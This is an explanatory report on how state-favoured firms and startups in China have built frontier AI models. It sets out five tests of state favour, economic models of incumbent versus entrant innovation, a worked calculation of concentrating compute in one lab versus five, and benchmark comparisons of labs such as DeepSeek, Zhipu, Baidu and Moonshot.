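# State-favoured firms and startups in the development of a country's frontier AI

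## What is a state-favoured firm, and how does a government favour one?

A state-favoured firm is a company that a government singles out for ownership, money, contracts, computing power, data, protection or official status. Governments have long backed such firms in steel, aircraft and telecommunications. Several now back them in frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date and the work of building them. Yet some of the strongest models have come from young private companies. In early 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged that R1 put Chinese models at the global frontier, and noted that China's own leaders seemed surprised. However, in CKGSB's *The AI revolution* (2025), a business-school article, Tilly Zhang,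 an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, put China about a year behind the best American model. Analysts call such a gap a capability lag, the time between a leading model reaching a score and a follower matching it.

Whether DeepSeek's success is evidence for or against state support depends on the company's relationship with the government when it built the model, which is harder to find out than it sounds.

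### What it takes to build frontier AI

Of the things AI firms need, governments talk most about compute, the chips and running time used to train and operate AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* argues that only the United States and China can realistically bring together enough compute, energy, data and talent. Chinese firms cannot secure enough compute with money alone, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. According to the Carnegie Endowment, stockpiles and chips that Nvidia redesigned to comply with the rules reduced the effect at first. But in testimony to the US House select committee on China in April 2026, Chan still named large-scale compute and capital as constraints on the industry.

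China produces many AI graduates, but Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that frontier progress depends on a much smaller group of experienced researchers, for whom American laboratories also compete. DeepSeek's R1 model slightly weakens this argument, since a small and largely homegrown team built it.

Models also need data, including text, code, images and recordings. Much of it comes from the open web, but governments also hold data and can choose whom to share it with. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, which is called distillation.

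All this costs far more than a young firm earns. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the startup Zhipu (now Z.ai) in 2019. In the first half of 2025 it had a net loss of $329 million, about twelve times its revenue of $27.3 million, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Unlike large internet companies, which can cover such losses from their other businesses, a startup has to keep finding investors.

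Developers also need freedom to choose a research direction, but the state's aims may differ from theirs. Chan says that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people across most intellectual work, while Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and robots. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, thinks this view underrates the Party's interest in AGI and describes frontier research and adoption as twin mandates. On either view, a firm that depends on state money has a reason to work on what officials currently want.

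### Kinds of firm

A state-owned enterprise is a firm in which the state holds a controlling share, though control does not always require a majority. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose guidelines many governments use, also counts the state as in control if it can appoint most of the board or the chief executive, or if it holds a minority stake and a shareholders' agreement gives it effective control. Whether a "golden share", usually a small holding with special rights, gives the state control depends on the powers it confers. Genuine regulation normally does not count as control. This exclusion matters in China, where regulators are heavily involved in private companies, because without it most of the AI industry there would count as state-owned.

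A national champion is a state-favoured firm, private or state-owned, that the government expects to represent the country in an industry. Writers use the label loosely. Kam applies it to Chinese AI startups as a group, and commentators now apply it to American AI firms too. The label alone is therefore weak evidence that a government has given a company anything.

An incumbent is a firm that was already large in another business, such as search, telecoms or e-commerce, when it began building AI models. A startup is a young private firm founded mainly to build AI, whoever invests in it later. These terms describe a firm's history, and a firm of either kind may or may not be state-favoured. For example, a city can buy shares in a startup, while a ministry can leave an incumbent to pay for its own models.

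China's government plans for a mix of state-owned and private firms. In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the research organisation RAND, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) describe a division of labour in which state-owned enterprises hold energy, telecoms and other heavy or security-sensitive industries, while private firms take fast-moving fields such as AI under political steering. RAND's earlier study *Full Stack* credits most of the growth in Chinese AI to private technology firms, with help from the state.

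### Five tests of favour

Five yes-or-no questions separate the main forms of favour:

- Does the state own shares in the firm or hold votes over it?
- Has a government body given the firm an official title or task?
- Does the firm depend on state customers?
- Does the state subsidise compute for the firm, or reserve it?
- Does the state protect the firm from rivals?

A yes shows favour of some kind, though not how much it was worth.

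Governments usually acquire shares in young firms through government venture capital funds, which invest directly or through other funds. China has had these funds since 2005, and the Carnegie Endowment counts an average of 238 new ones a year between 2013 and 2018, many in inland regions that private investors avoided. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes a more recent push, with national AI funds and hundreds of billions of yuan in commitments. Zhang estimates that the Chinese government has taken part in more than 60% of generative-AI investment deals since 2020. If that is right, we can learn little from the mere fact that the state holds shares in a firm, and the size of the stake and the votes attached to it matter more.

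In return, the state gets influence, and often local investment. DiPippo and colleagues describe funds with geographic restrictions, short time horizons and politicised choices. They also describe "special management shares", the Chinese version of the golden share, which can give officials a say without a majority stake. Party cells, which are branches of the Communist Party inside a company, are another source of influence. They are a poor sign of favour, because a survey found that half of China's private firms had them by 2018.

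Some official titles carry much more weight than others. By late 2024 China's industry ministry had named about 14,600 "Little Giants", specialised small and medium-sized firms that receive targeted credit, equity, tax breaks and priority in public purchasing. Nearly 90% of them were manufacturers. With so many holders, the title hardly makes a firm a national champion. The "national team" of AI firms that China's science ministry began naming in 2017 was far more selective. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes authorities tasking leading firms with building AI ecosystems. The government wants these firms to work on its own priorities. DiPippo and colleagues think the system rewards political positioning alongside commercial performance, and sometimes over it.

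A state contract can be worth more to a young company than a grant, because it brings revenue and a reference for the next buyer. Chen, in *Zhipu makes AI products using LLMs*, ranks government bodies and state-owned enterprises among China's biggest spenders on software. China Mobile and China Telecom buy AI models from outside suppliers. American Affairs lists procurement mandates, which are orders that steer public purchasing, among the tools of Chinese policy. State buyers expect customised systems and sometimes pay late. DiPippo and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 4.5 trillion yuan in overdue public-sector bills, despite a rule that small suppliers be paid within 60 days. Because the test for a state-favoured firm is dependence, a firm that could lose its government contracts and carry on much as before does not meet it.

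The state can lower the price of compute for a firm or guarantee access to it. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes provinces and cities that offer vouchers covering part of a firm's bill for computing time, along with subsidies for models and incentives for talent. These local governments hope to speed up adoption and build a local AI industry. As an example of guaranteed access, MERICS describes how the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab brings organisations together to pool scarce computing resources for training models. When chips are short, guaranteed access may be worth more than a discount. Either can also be worth very little, and Kam notes reports of government-backed data centres standing largely idle.

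A government can protect firms by keeping foreign competitors out or by giving them favourable rules at home. OECD's *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (2024) finds that state enterprises receive relatively more industrial subsidy than private competitors and can also benefit from favourable treatment under competition law. China's private technology firms had broader protection. The Carnegie Endowment argues that regulation and censorship shielded their home market from major Western competitors between 2017 and 2020, and DiPippo and colleagues report that restrictions on telecoms and cloud computing remained afterwards. The protected firms must accept the government's content rules and discipline. Regulators halted the stock-market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, in 2020 and fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan in 2021 for monopolistic practices.

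Protecting a whole national industry from foreign competition does not by itself make a firm state-favoured, because it favours no firm over its domestic competitors. Such protection helps explain why Chinese companies do well against foreign ones in China, but it cannot explain why DeepSeek did better than a Chinese competitor.

### Six Chinese firms at the end of 2024

China Telecom is clearly a state-favoured firm. A mid-2024 report by the company names its state-owned parent, China Telecommunications Corporation, as controlling shareholder. According to China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, the company ran several national-level innovation platforms and built its own trillion-parameter model. Together with 50 partners, it could draw on 62 EFLOPS of computing power, or 62 quintillion calculations a second. Even so, it offered DeepSeek's models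 on its cloud alongside its own.

Zhipu had state-backed investors before 2025, although Chen describes it as relying on private capital until that year, when Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Beijing invested 2 billion yuan between them. Yicai Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Raises USD412 Million in Latest Fundraiser* reports that a state-backed investor, Beijing Zhongguancun Science City, led a round in September 2024, and that state-backed institutions joined another in December. Shen, in *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing, Shenzhen government funds as shareholders*, found that a Beijing government fund held 1.49% of the company in November 2024. These investments did not give the state control. Chang and Li (2025), in *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO*, report that the founders and their allies held about 37% of the votes, with no single controlling shareholder. The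 Exchange Asia's *China’s AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers* credits Zhipu's backers, including local government funds, with helping it win contracts from state-owned enterprises.

DeepSeek's position is less clear. In March 2025 TMTPOST's *Zhipu AI Secures Over US$ 138 Million in Strategic Funding* called the Zhipu deal the first investment by Hangzhou's state capital in large AI models. The article also listed DeepSeek among six local firms the city had supported earlier. Both statements can be true only if the city supported DeepSeek without buying shares, perhaps through grants or cheap premises.

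| Firm | State shares or votes | Official title or task | Dependence on state customers | Subsidised or reserved compute | Protection from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom (state-owned incumbent) | Yes, control, per China Telecom | Yes, national platforms, per China Telecom | Probably not; mobile and wireline services made up 68% of service revenue, per China Telecom | Yes, in effect: the state-controlled firm has its own, per China Telecom | Yes, limits on foreign entry, per DiPippo and colleagues |
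| Huawei (incumbent) | Not established; chip arm non-state, per DiPippo and colleagues | Not established | Not established | Not established | Industry-wide, per Carnegie Endowment |
| iFlytek (incumbent) | No control, per DiPippo and colleagues; minority stake not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Industry-wide, per Carnegie Endowment |
| Alibaba (incumbent) | No control, per DiPippo and colleagues; minority stake not established | Not established | Probably not; very profitable core business, per Chen | Not established | Industry-wide, per Carnegie Endowment |
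| Zhipu (startup) | Yes, minority, per Shen | Not established | Disputed; state firms among its customers, per The Exchange Asia | Not established | Industry-wide, per Carnegie Endowment |
| DeepSeek (startup) | Not established; earlier city support disputed, per TMTPOST | Not established | Not established | Not established | Industry-wide, per Carnegie Endowment |

A firm marked "not established" may still have been state-favoured. Vouchers and cheap computing time can leave little public trace, and a title from 2017 may or may not have carried any privileges seven years later. The Carnegie Endowment treats Huawei's rise in 5G mobile networks as a success of state-led development. That is a fair reason to call Huawei state-favoured in telecoms equipment, but applying the label to its AI models requires evidence about those models.

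State backing changes over time, so the rest of this report classifies a firm by its status when it built the model in question. Zhipu had far more city money behind it by the middle of 2025 than a year earlier, and the state took a stake in DeepSeek only in 2026. Classifying firms by their latest shareholders would credit the state with models built before it invested. R1 therefore counts as the work of a startup without established state favour, and the models that Zhipu built in 2025 count as the work of a state-favoured firm.

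## Why might chosen firms or newcomers be better at frontier AI?

Long before AI was an industry, economists argued about whether established firms or newcomers innovate more. In the 1930s and 1940s, Joseph Schumpeter maintained that large firms can support research more steadily than small competitors can. Most of the debate since then concerns a firm's age and market position, not its relationship with a government. Arguments about incumbents therefore apply to state-favoured firms only when the state favours incumbents, or when state protection puts a young firm in an incumbent's position.

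### What an incumbent has to lose

The classic argument for newcomers comes from Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which compares what an invention is worth to a protected monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who has no existing profits. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year from its present product, and a new technology would earn its owner 150. The new technology would add only 50 to the incumbent's profits. A newcomer that displaces the incumbent would gain the full 150, so it can justify spending three times as much on research. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the incumbent's new profits replace its old ones.

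Arrow modelled inventions that lower production costs, and proved that the newcomer's incentive is larger even when the improvement is too small to drive the old technology out of the market. However, the ratio between the two incentives shrinks as the invention gets bigger. If the new technology were worth 1,000 instead of 150, the incumbent would gain 900 and the newcomer 1,000. A company that expects AGI to be worth many times its present business therefore has little reason to hold back. The replacement effect should be strongest where an incumbent expects only moderate profits from AI and a loss of existing sales, such as a search company whose chatbot answers questions that used to bring in advertising.

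For some incumbents, AI adds to their existing business. A cloud company rents out more computing time when its customers run AI models, whoever built them, so China Telecom has a reason to offer DeepSeek's models alongside its own. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) warns that Arrow's result does not always hold for new products. A monopolist can sometimes earn more from an invention than a newcomer that has only the new product, by selling the old product to customers who will pay little and the new one to customers who will pay more. The newcomer's advantage is more likely to hold if the new product makes the old one obsolete and competition in the old product was already intense.

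Arrow's monopolist also had no reason to fear that somebody else would invent the new technology first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery added this threat in a 1982 model, which Gilbert restates in the survey. An incumbent and a newcomer bid for a patent, and the higher bidder always wins. Suppose that the incumbent would earn 150 if it owned both technologies. If the newcomer wins instead, the two firms compete, and lower prices leave the incumbent with 40 and the newcomer with 70. The newcomer will therefore bid up to 70. The incumbent will bid up to 110, the difference between 150 and 40, so it wins the patent.

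The incumbent outbids the newcomer whenever the monopoly profit (here 150) exceeds the two firms' combined profits under competition (here 110). It usually does, because competition lowers total profit. But if the new technology makes the old one worthless, a winning newcomer would earn the full 150 and the incumbent nothing, so both would bid up to 150.

The two models differ in what happens if the incumbent does nothing. In Arrow's model it keeps its profit of 100, while in Gilbert and Newbery's it may face a rival. Gilbert and Newbery's bidding model seems closer to the position of a large technology company that has watched startups release popular chatbots. But it needs strong assumptions, two of which other economists soon challenged.

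Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, dropped the assumption that the winner is certain and modelled a race in which spending only improves a firm's chances. In that model the incumbent invests less than the challenger because of the replacement effect. The incumbent keeps earning its 100 until somebody succeeds, so its own research brings the end of that income closer. Gilbert accepts this for inventions that make the old technology worthless, but adds that for lesser inventions it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the challenger.

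The other challenge came from Salant (1982), whose *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* showed that if firms can sell patent rights, an entrant that is better at research always wins the patent race. The incumbent then does better to buy the invention than to outspend the entrant. In AI, the equivalent would be an incumbent that licenses a startup's model or invests in the startup.

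Patents matter less in AI than in any of these models. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers, and developers can distil a rival's model. When a firm cannot keep a discovery to itself, size becomes an advantage because the firm profits mainly by using the discovery in its own operations. A company with a billion users gains far more from a cheaper way of running a model than a startup with a million. Gilbert found modest support in the empirical literature for the claim that better production methods are most profitable for large businesses. For new products, he found little evidence that monopoly encourages innovation and some evidence that competition does.

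### Changes that established firms miss

An incumbent with strong incentives to innovate can still fail to see what a new technology requires. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) studied changes in how the parts of a product fit together, rather than in the parts themselves. Xerox invented the core technology of plain-paper copiers but took almost eight years to answer competitors' smaller machines, and lost half its market share in that time. RCA's engineers built a portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony then entered the American market with radios using technology licensed from RCA.

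Henderson and Clark attribute such failures to the way organisations store knowledge. Once an industry settles on a design, a firm arranges its teams around the main parts of the product. Engineers learn whom to talk to, what information to ignore and which solutions to try first. When the design changes, an established firm has to unlearn these habits, which a newcomer never formed. In a company that makes ceiling fans, for example, the people who design the motor and the blades know what to tell each other. A portable fan has much the same parts, but its motor sits in the room, and the motor's size and weight affect the rest of the design. The two teams keep discussing the wrong things, and nobody notices until the design fails.

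Henderson and Clark's main evidence comes from machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. They gathered data on every development project in the industry between 1962 and 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The industry went through four changes in how the parts of the machine fitted together, and each time a new entrant took the lead. One of these changes was simply to hold the patterned mask a small distance from the wafer instead of pressing the two together. But Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of the problem, so we cannot infer from it how often established firms lose in general.

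A frontier model also has parts that must fit together, such as the training data, network design, training stages and chips. A lab that designs its model around the limits of its chips may gain a lot without inventing a new part. On this argument, incumbents with large, older AI departments organised around earlier products, such as translation or speech recognition, are most at risk. A telecoms company that has never built a model has little to unlearn but also little relevant experience. A startup forms habits as it grows, so the advantage of being new should fade after a few generations of models.

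### Risk and rescue

Arrow expected private firms to spend too little on research, because the results are uncertain and other firms can use them without paying. He did not conclude that governments should leave research to newcomers. A government can bear risks that would ruin a single company. Large corporations can bear some of these risks by running many projects that are each small compared with their revenue, but a startup usually cannot.

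Arrow also saw that insuring a firm against failed research would give it less reason to succeed, just as fire insurance makes owners less careful. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied a version of this problem in which the insurance is informal and has no clear limit. In Kornai's *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), a firm has a soft budget constraint when another institution, usually the state, will cover its overspending, for example through subsidies, tax exemptions or cheap credit. The more likely the firm thinks a rescue is, the softer the constraint becomes and the less efficiently the firm works.

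Suppose a lab is partway through a disappointing project. Finishing it would cost another 100 and bring in 60 on average. A firm spending its own money would stop, but one that sees an even chance of the government paying the bill expects to spend only 50, so it would carry on. The project also ties up chips and researchers that the lab could have used for something better, which may be the larger loss when both are scarce.

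Startups can have soft budgets too. A company with losses like Zhipu's depends on investors who are willing to keep paying. Private investors can refuse the next round if they lose confidence, while officials who have publicly chosen a national champion may be reluctant to let it fail. This difference is one of degree and depends on the investors and officials involved. A soft budget can even help at the start, since it lets a firm attempt something a cautious one would avoid. It does harm later, when the firm should stop but can keep going. A government could limit this harm by backing several firms and dropping the weakest, provided the firms believe it will do so.

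### The case for scale

When a product requires a very large investment before the first sale, only a few firms can earn enough to recover it. Gilbert describes the economist John Sutton's result that the larger the unrecoverable cost of entry, the more concentrated the industry must be. Frontier AI seems to have a large entry cost of this kind. A government can lower this cost for a firm by giving it compute, but spreading the same compute over many firms may leave all of them too small.

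Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effect of training compute on a model's test score from the effects of its release date, its developer and other factors specific to the model. For the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements in method that spread across the whole field were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

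The test was MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. By the study's estimates, a model that scores 50% after correction for guessing would have scored about 37% with a fifth of the compute. The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it does not cover R1. Its compute figures for the large proprietary models are outsiders' estimates, but the main findings hold without them.

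Skill mattered much more below the frontier. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, and the efficient ones were not always newcomers. Microsoft, an incumbent, measured about 60 times as efficient as the average small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Weak evidence suggests that developers of small models look more efficient on this measure, so the gap is not a reliable ranking of the two companies' best work.

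### One lab or five?

Suppose a government has a fixed amount of compute and can give it all to one lab or divide it equally among five. The following calculation uses simplified assumptions to illustrate when each choice produces the better model.

A model's capability can be measured by its effective compute, which is the compute used to train it multiplied by how efficiently the lab used it. On a scale that counts powers of ten, a tenfold increase adds 1. Splitting the budget equally among five labs lowers each lab's score by 0.70, since 5 is 10 to the power of 0.70, but it gives the government five attempts, of which only the best matters. If the labs are equally good on average and their results vary independently along a bell curve, the best of the five will be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean.

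Five labs are therefore better than one if 1.16 times the spread is more than 0.70, which requires a spread above about 0.60. With a spread of 0.50, the best of five labs gains 0.58 and loses 0.70, so it has about three-quarters of the single lab's effective compute. With a spread of 0.80, it gains 0.93 and has 1.7 times the single lab's effective compute.

Labs in one country often try similar things because they hire from the same universities, read the same papers and buy the same chips. If five labs share a mistaken idea, having five does not help. When the correlation between their results is *r*, the gain from taking the best is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), and the spread above which five labs are better rises to 0.60/√(1 − *r*), or about 0.85 at a correlation of 0.5. A government that divides its money among five firms but gives them all the same technical plan has all the disadvantages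 of dividing it and only a small part of the benefit.

Publishing methods strengthens the case for having several labs. Suppose there are two rounds of training and improvements in method add up from one round to the next. If the five labs keep their methods secret, each has to build on its own first result, and the threshold is about 0.42. If they publish after the first round, all five can start the second from the best method found, and the threshold falls to 0.30. Arrow similarly argued, without the numbers, that because nobody knows early in a line of research which approach is best, it is better to start with a wide variety and drop the less promising ones as results come in. This requires information to flow freely between projects, which competing firms have reasons to prevent. Publication also helps foreign labs, so it may raise a country's capability without improving its position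 relative to others.

The figures in Mertens and colleagues give a rough idea of the spread. Among models from the same major developer, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If efficiency follows a bell curve, the spread is about 0.63, just above the basic threshold. But a single lab can capture some of this variation itself by testing many designs in small runs and scaling up the best. Only the differences between developers require separate labs, and their estimated effects imply a spread of about 0.46, which is below the threshold. These estimates are imprecise, cover many models far from the frontier, and are so close to the threshold that modest changes in the assumptions reverse the answer.

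### Where the calculation fails for AI

The least realistic assumption is the fixed budget. Private investors decide how much to put into AI, and five labs with different backers may raise far more between them than one lab would. If they raise twice as much in total, the threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.34. If they raise five times as much, each has as much compute as the single lab would have had, so there is no loss from having five labs. The budget is closer to fixed where the supply of chips limits a country more than money does, as in China under American export controls. The same is true in smaller countries that depend on public money, which is one reason South Korea has debated whether to pool its resources.

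The calculation also assumes that the single lab is average, whereas people who favour concentration usually assume that the state can pick one of the best. Suppose that officials rate five labs before any has trained a model, and that their ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the eventual results. Giving all the money to the top-rated lab then beats dividing it unless the spread exceeds 1.20. If the ratings are unrelated to the results, the threshold returns to 0.60. It falls further if officials favour politically connected labs and those labs tend to do worse research.

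| Assumption | Five labs are better if the spread exceeds |
|---|---|
| Independent labs, fixed budget, average lab chosen | 0.60 |
| Results correlated at 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Two rounds, methods kept secret | 0.42 |
| Two rounds, methods published after the first | 0.30 |
| Five labs raise twice the budget | 0.34 |
| State's ratings correlated at 0.5 with results | 1.20 |

In a comment published with Arrow's essay, the RAND economist C. J. Hitch used changes in American military purchasing to give reasons to doubt that officials can judge so well in advance. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the Army Air Corps flew them against each other and gave the winner a production contract. By the early 1960s, a new aircraft or missile could cost between $500 million and $2 billion to develop, and the Air Force usually chose from drawings. Hitch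 thought it hard to choose wisely at that stage. Companies made optimistic promises, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic, and the winner then faced no competition.

Officials can test models that AI labs have already released, which should make it easier to tell good labs from bad. But a lab needs a lot of compute to build a convincing model in the first place. A state that waits for proof will often back firms that have already managed without its help, but if it moves earlier, it has to judge labs by their plans.

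Other assumptions could bias the estimate either way. Compute is easy to split five ways, but a small group of experienced researchers may not be, and a team that loses its best people could lose more than 0.70. Below some minimum size, a lab may be unable to attempt a frontier model at all. However, real results may include more extreme successes than a bell curve allows, which would make additional attempts more valuable.

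### The best of fifty and the best of five

Comparing startups with chosen firms by their best models can mislead when there are more startups. Suppose that a country has 50 startups and 5 state-favoured firms, and that all 55 are equally good on average, with the same compute and the same spread of results. Each firm has the same chance of building the best model, so a startup will build it 91% of the time. An observer who looked only at the best model would wrongly conclude that startups were better at AI and that the government had chosen badly.

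The margin can also be large. On average, the best of 50 results is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.16 for the best of 5. With a standard deviation of 0.60 orders of magnitude, the best startup would have about 4.5 times the effective compute of the best chosen firm. Even if the state gave each of its firms five times a startup's compute, the two groups' best models would be about equally good.

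DeepSeek's success with R1 is weak evidence that a typical Chinese startup is better than a typical state-favoured firm. It is stronger evidence against the claim that a firm must be chosen to reach the frontier, since a single counterexample is enough to refute that. To compare the two groups fairly, we would need to know how many firms of each kind tried, how much compute they had, and what share reached a given score by a given date. The firms that tried and failed are the hardest to count, especially startups that closed or gave up building their own models before anyone had tested one.

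## How have China's chosen firms and its startups performed?

China's government published a list of favoured AI companies several years before language models became the industry's main product, so we can compare the firms it chose with those it did not over most of a decade. The results favour startups less than DeepSeek's fame suggests, partly because Alibaba, one of the first four companies on the list, now builds some of China's best models.

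### The national team

In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology posted a notice naming four companies, soon known as the AI national team, and gave each a field. According to Meng and Dai's *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’*, the search company Baidu got autonomous driving, and Alibaba's cloud-computing division got "city brains", systems that manage traffic and other parts of urban life. Tencent, which runs games and video platforms, got computer vision for medical diagnosis, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek got voice technology.

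The ministry added SenseTime, for computer vision, in 2018, and the list reached 15 companies in August 2019. According to DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019), other organisations could still apply after that, and a panel of experts judged applicants on their technology and the results they expected. The article also includes Huawei among the endorsed companies.

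Each member had to build an "open innovation platform" in its field, which meant sharing data and software with smaller firms, supporting them and reporting to the government every year. In return it got official endorsement and access that only the state could grant. Baidu got space to test driverless cars, while Alibaba got access to city infrastructure, Tencent to public medical data, iFlytek to the courts and SenseTime to surveillance systems. DigiChina describes little direct funding and thinks companies would probably have built such platforms without a central plan. The ministry chose firms that already led their fields, so a member's later success is weak evidence that membership helped.

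None of the first five fields was general language models. iFlytek's came closest, but its projects under the scheme were applications such as case-handling software for Shanghai's courts and voice recognition for school oral exams. The ministry could hardly have chosen general language models as a field in 2017, since OpenAI did not release its first GPT model until the following year. We can therefore use the list to judge whether officials could recognise strong AI companies, but not how well they would have chosen a developer of frontier models, because they were not trying to choose one.

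### Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime

Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to invited users in March 2023, earlier than most Chinese competitors, but came under pressure from DeepSeek's R1 two years later. In March 2025 Baidu released Ernie 4.5 and a reasoning model, Ernie X1, and made its chatbot free several weeks earlier than planned. Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent attempt to regain momentum.

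Baidu's next models did better, at least on some measures. It released ERNIE 5.0 in November 2025 and claimed, according to VentureBeat, that the model beat versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at reading documents and charts. A month later, a preview version scored 1,451 on LMArena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Pandaily's *Baidu’s ERNIE 5.0 Preview Tops LMSYS Arena, Surpassing GPT-5.2* (2025) ranked it first in the world, though other reports ranked it second. ERNIE 5.1 came out in May 2026 and placed fourth in LMArena's search ranking, according to Codersera's *Baidu ERNIE 5.1*.

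These results show that Baidu was still competing. But people vote for answers they like to read, which is only loosely related to whether a model can finish a long programming task or solve a hard physics problem. Baidu also chose which of its own test results to publicise. In early November 2026, ERNIE 5.0 had no score on the broad index run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis had introduced that version of the index only a week earlier, so the missing score may only mean that it had not retested a year-old model.

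Huawei has built its Pangu models since 2021, and much of their use is in industry. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* cites state media reports that Huawei, iFlytek and the state-owned operator China Mobile helped the state oil company PetroChina build a model for geological research and office work. Such work fits what the government asked of iFlytek in particular, but it provides little evidence of how good the companies' general models are. Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime have no established scores on a broad independent index that would allow a comparison with DeepSeek or Alibaba.

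Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. It charts the leading Chinese models from 2023 to mid-2025 and concludes that DeepSeek and Alibaba did most to advance the Chinese frontier. The national team's specialist firms may have had good models in that period, but they did not lead.

### The state telecoms companies

China's state-owned telecoms operators began developing language models with money, data centres and government customers, but less experience of building AI. According to Trivium China, China Mobile's Jiutian was the first general-purpose foundation model from an enterprise owned by the central government. China Telecom's main model is Xingchen. In February 2025 Premier Li Qiang urged state-owned enterprises to spend more on AI and experiment with it, and several responded with their own models.

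MERICS's *Chinese telcos join rush to build AI models despite chip shortage* reports that China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom were each spending more than 10 billion yuan on AI servers and on selling models as a service. One of China Mobile's 12 computing centres had nearly 4,000 AI chips, a third of them Chinese, and could perform a quintillion calculations a second. MERICS doubts that the operators can compete without private partners. Their cloud businesses had mainly served government bodies and other state-owned enterprises, and Xingchen was doing the same. MERICS analyst Rebecca Arcesati warns that operators building their own models could make poor use of the country's limited computing power.

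A rough calculation suggests that a lack of chips did not hold China Mobile back. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a startup, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, one of the best Chinese models when it came out in January 2026. The China Mobile centre could do that many in 67 days at full speed, or in about five and a half months at a more realistic 40% of full speed. These estimates leave out failed experiments and the time the centre spends serving customers, and a data centre's headline speed depends on how precise the calculations are. Still, China Mobile has 12 such centres and could probably have attempted a model of that size if it had the researchers and wanted to.

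Trivium China examined several models from state-owned enterprises and found that only China Mobile's appeared to come from real in-house innovation. Neither Jiutian nor Xingchen has an established score on a broad independent index.

### Platforms and startups

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had large online businesses before they built language models. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian dates Alibaba's first generative AI services to 2022, the earliest among the major Chinese developers. Alibaba then released new versions of its Qwen models so often that at least eight appear on the Artificial Analysis chart covering 2023 to mid-2025. ByteDance has one model on the chart. All three companies also added AI to their existing products, such as ByteDance's video app Douyin and its office software Lark.

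Startups had reached the top of the Chinese field before R1. The same chart includes Yi-Large from 01.AI, Baichuan 4 from Baichuan, Step 2 from StepFun and GLM-4-Plus from Zhipu. DeepSeek, which belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, was on the chart with a 67-billion-parameter model long before the company became famous. The field was still close just after R1. In February 2025, People's Daily Online's *Another Chinese AI model, Alibaba’s Qwen2.5-Max, enters global top 10* reported that Alibaba's new model had joined R1, which was tied for third, in the top ten of Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called.

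Moonshot is a startup founded in March 2023. Its Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67 on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2025, which Artificial Analysis (2025) called the highest score yet for an open-weight model. MiniMax-M2, from the startup MiniMax, scored 61, and the best open-weight Qwen model scored 57. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1 trillion for the Kimi K2 series, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

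Incumbents outside the internet business have also caught up. In April 2026 a model from Xiaomi, best known for its phones, scored 54 points, the same as Kimi K2.6 and two more than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed the three as the world's leading open-weight models.

### Comparing the groups on one scale

Artificial Analysis regularly replaces the tests in its index with harder ones, so scores from different versions of the index cannot be compared directly. Kimi K2.6 scored 54, lower than the 67 Kimi K2 Thinking scored five months earlier, although K2.6 is the better model. Kimi K3's score fell from 57 in July 2026 to 44 in September, after the index changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

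The Epoch Capabilities Index is better for comparisons over time. It combines many tests into one scale, and Epoch AI explains that this allows comparisons between models released so far apart that any single test would be too easy for the newer one or too hard for the older one. On this scale, the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

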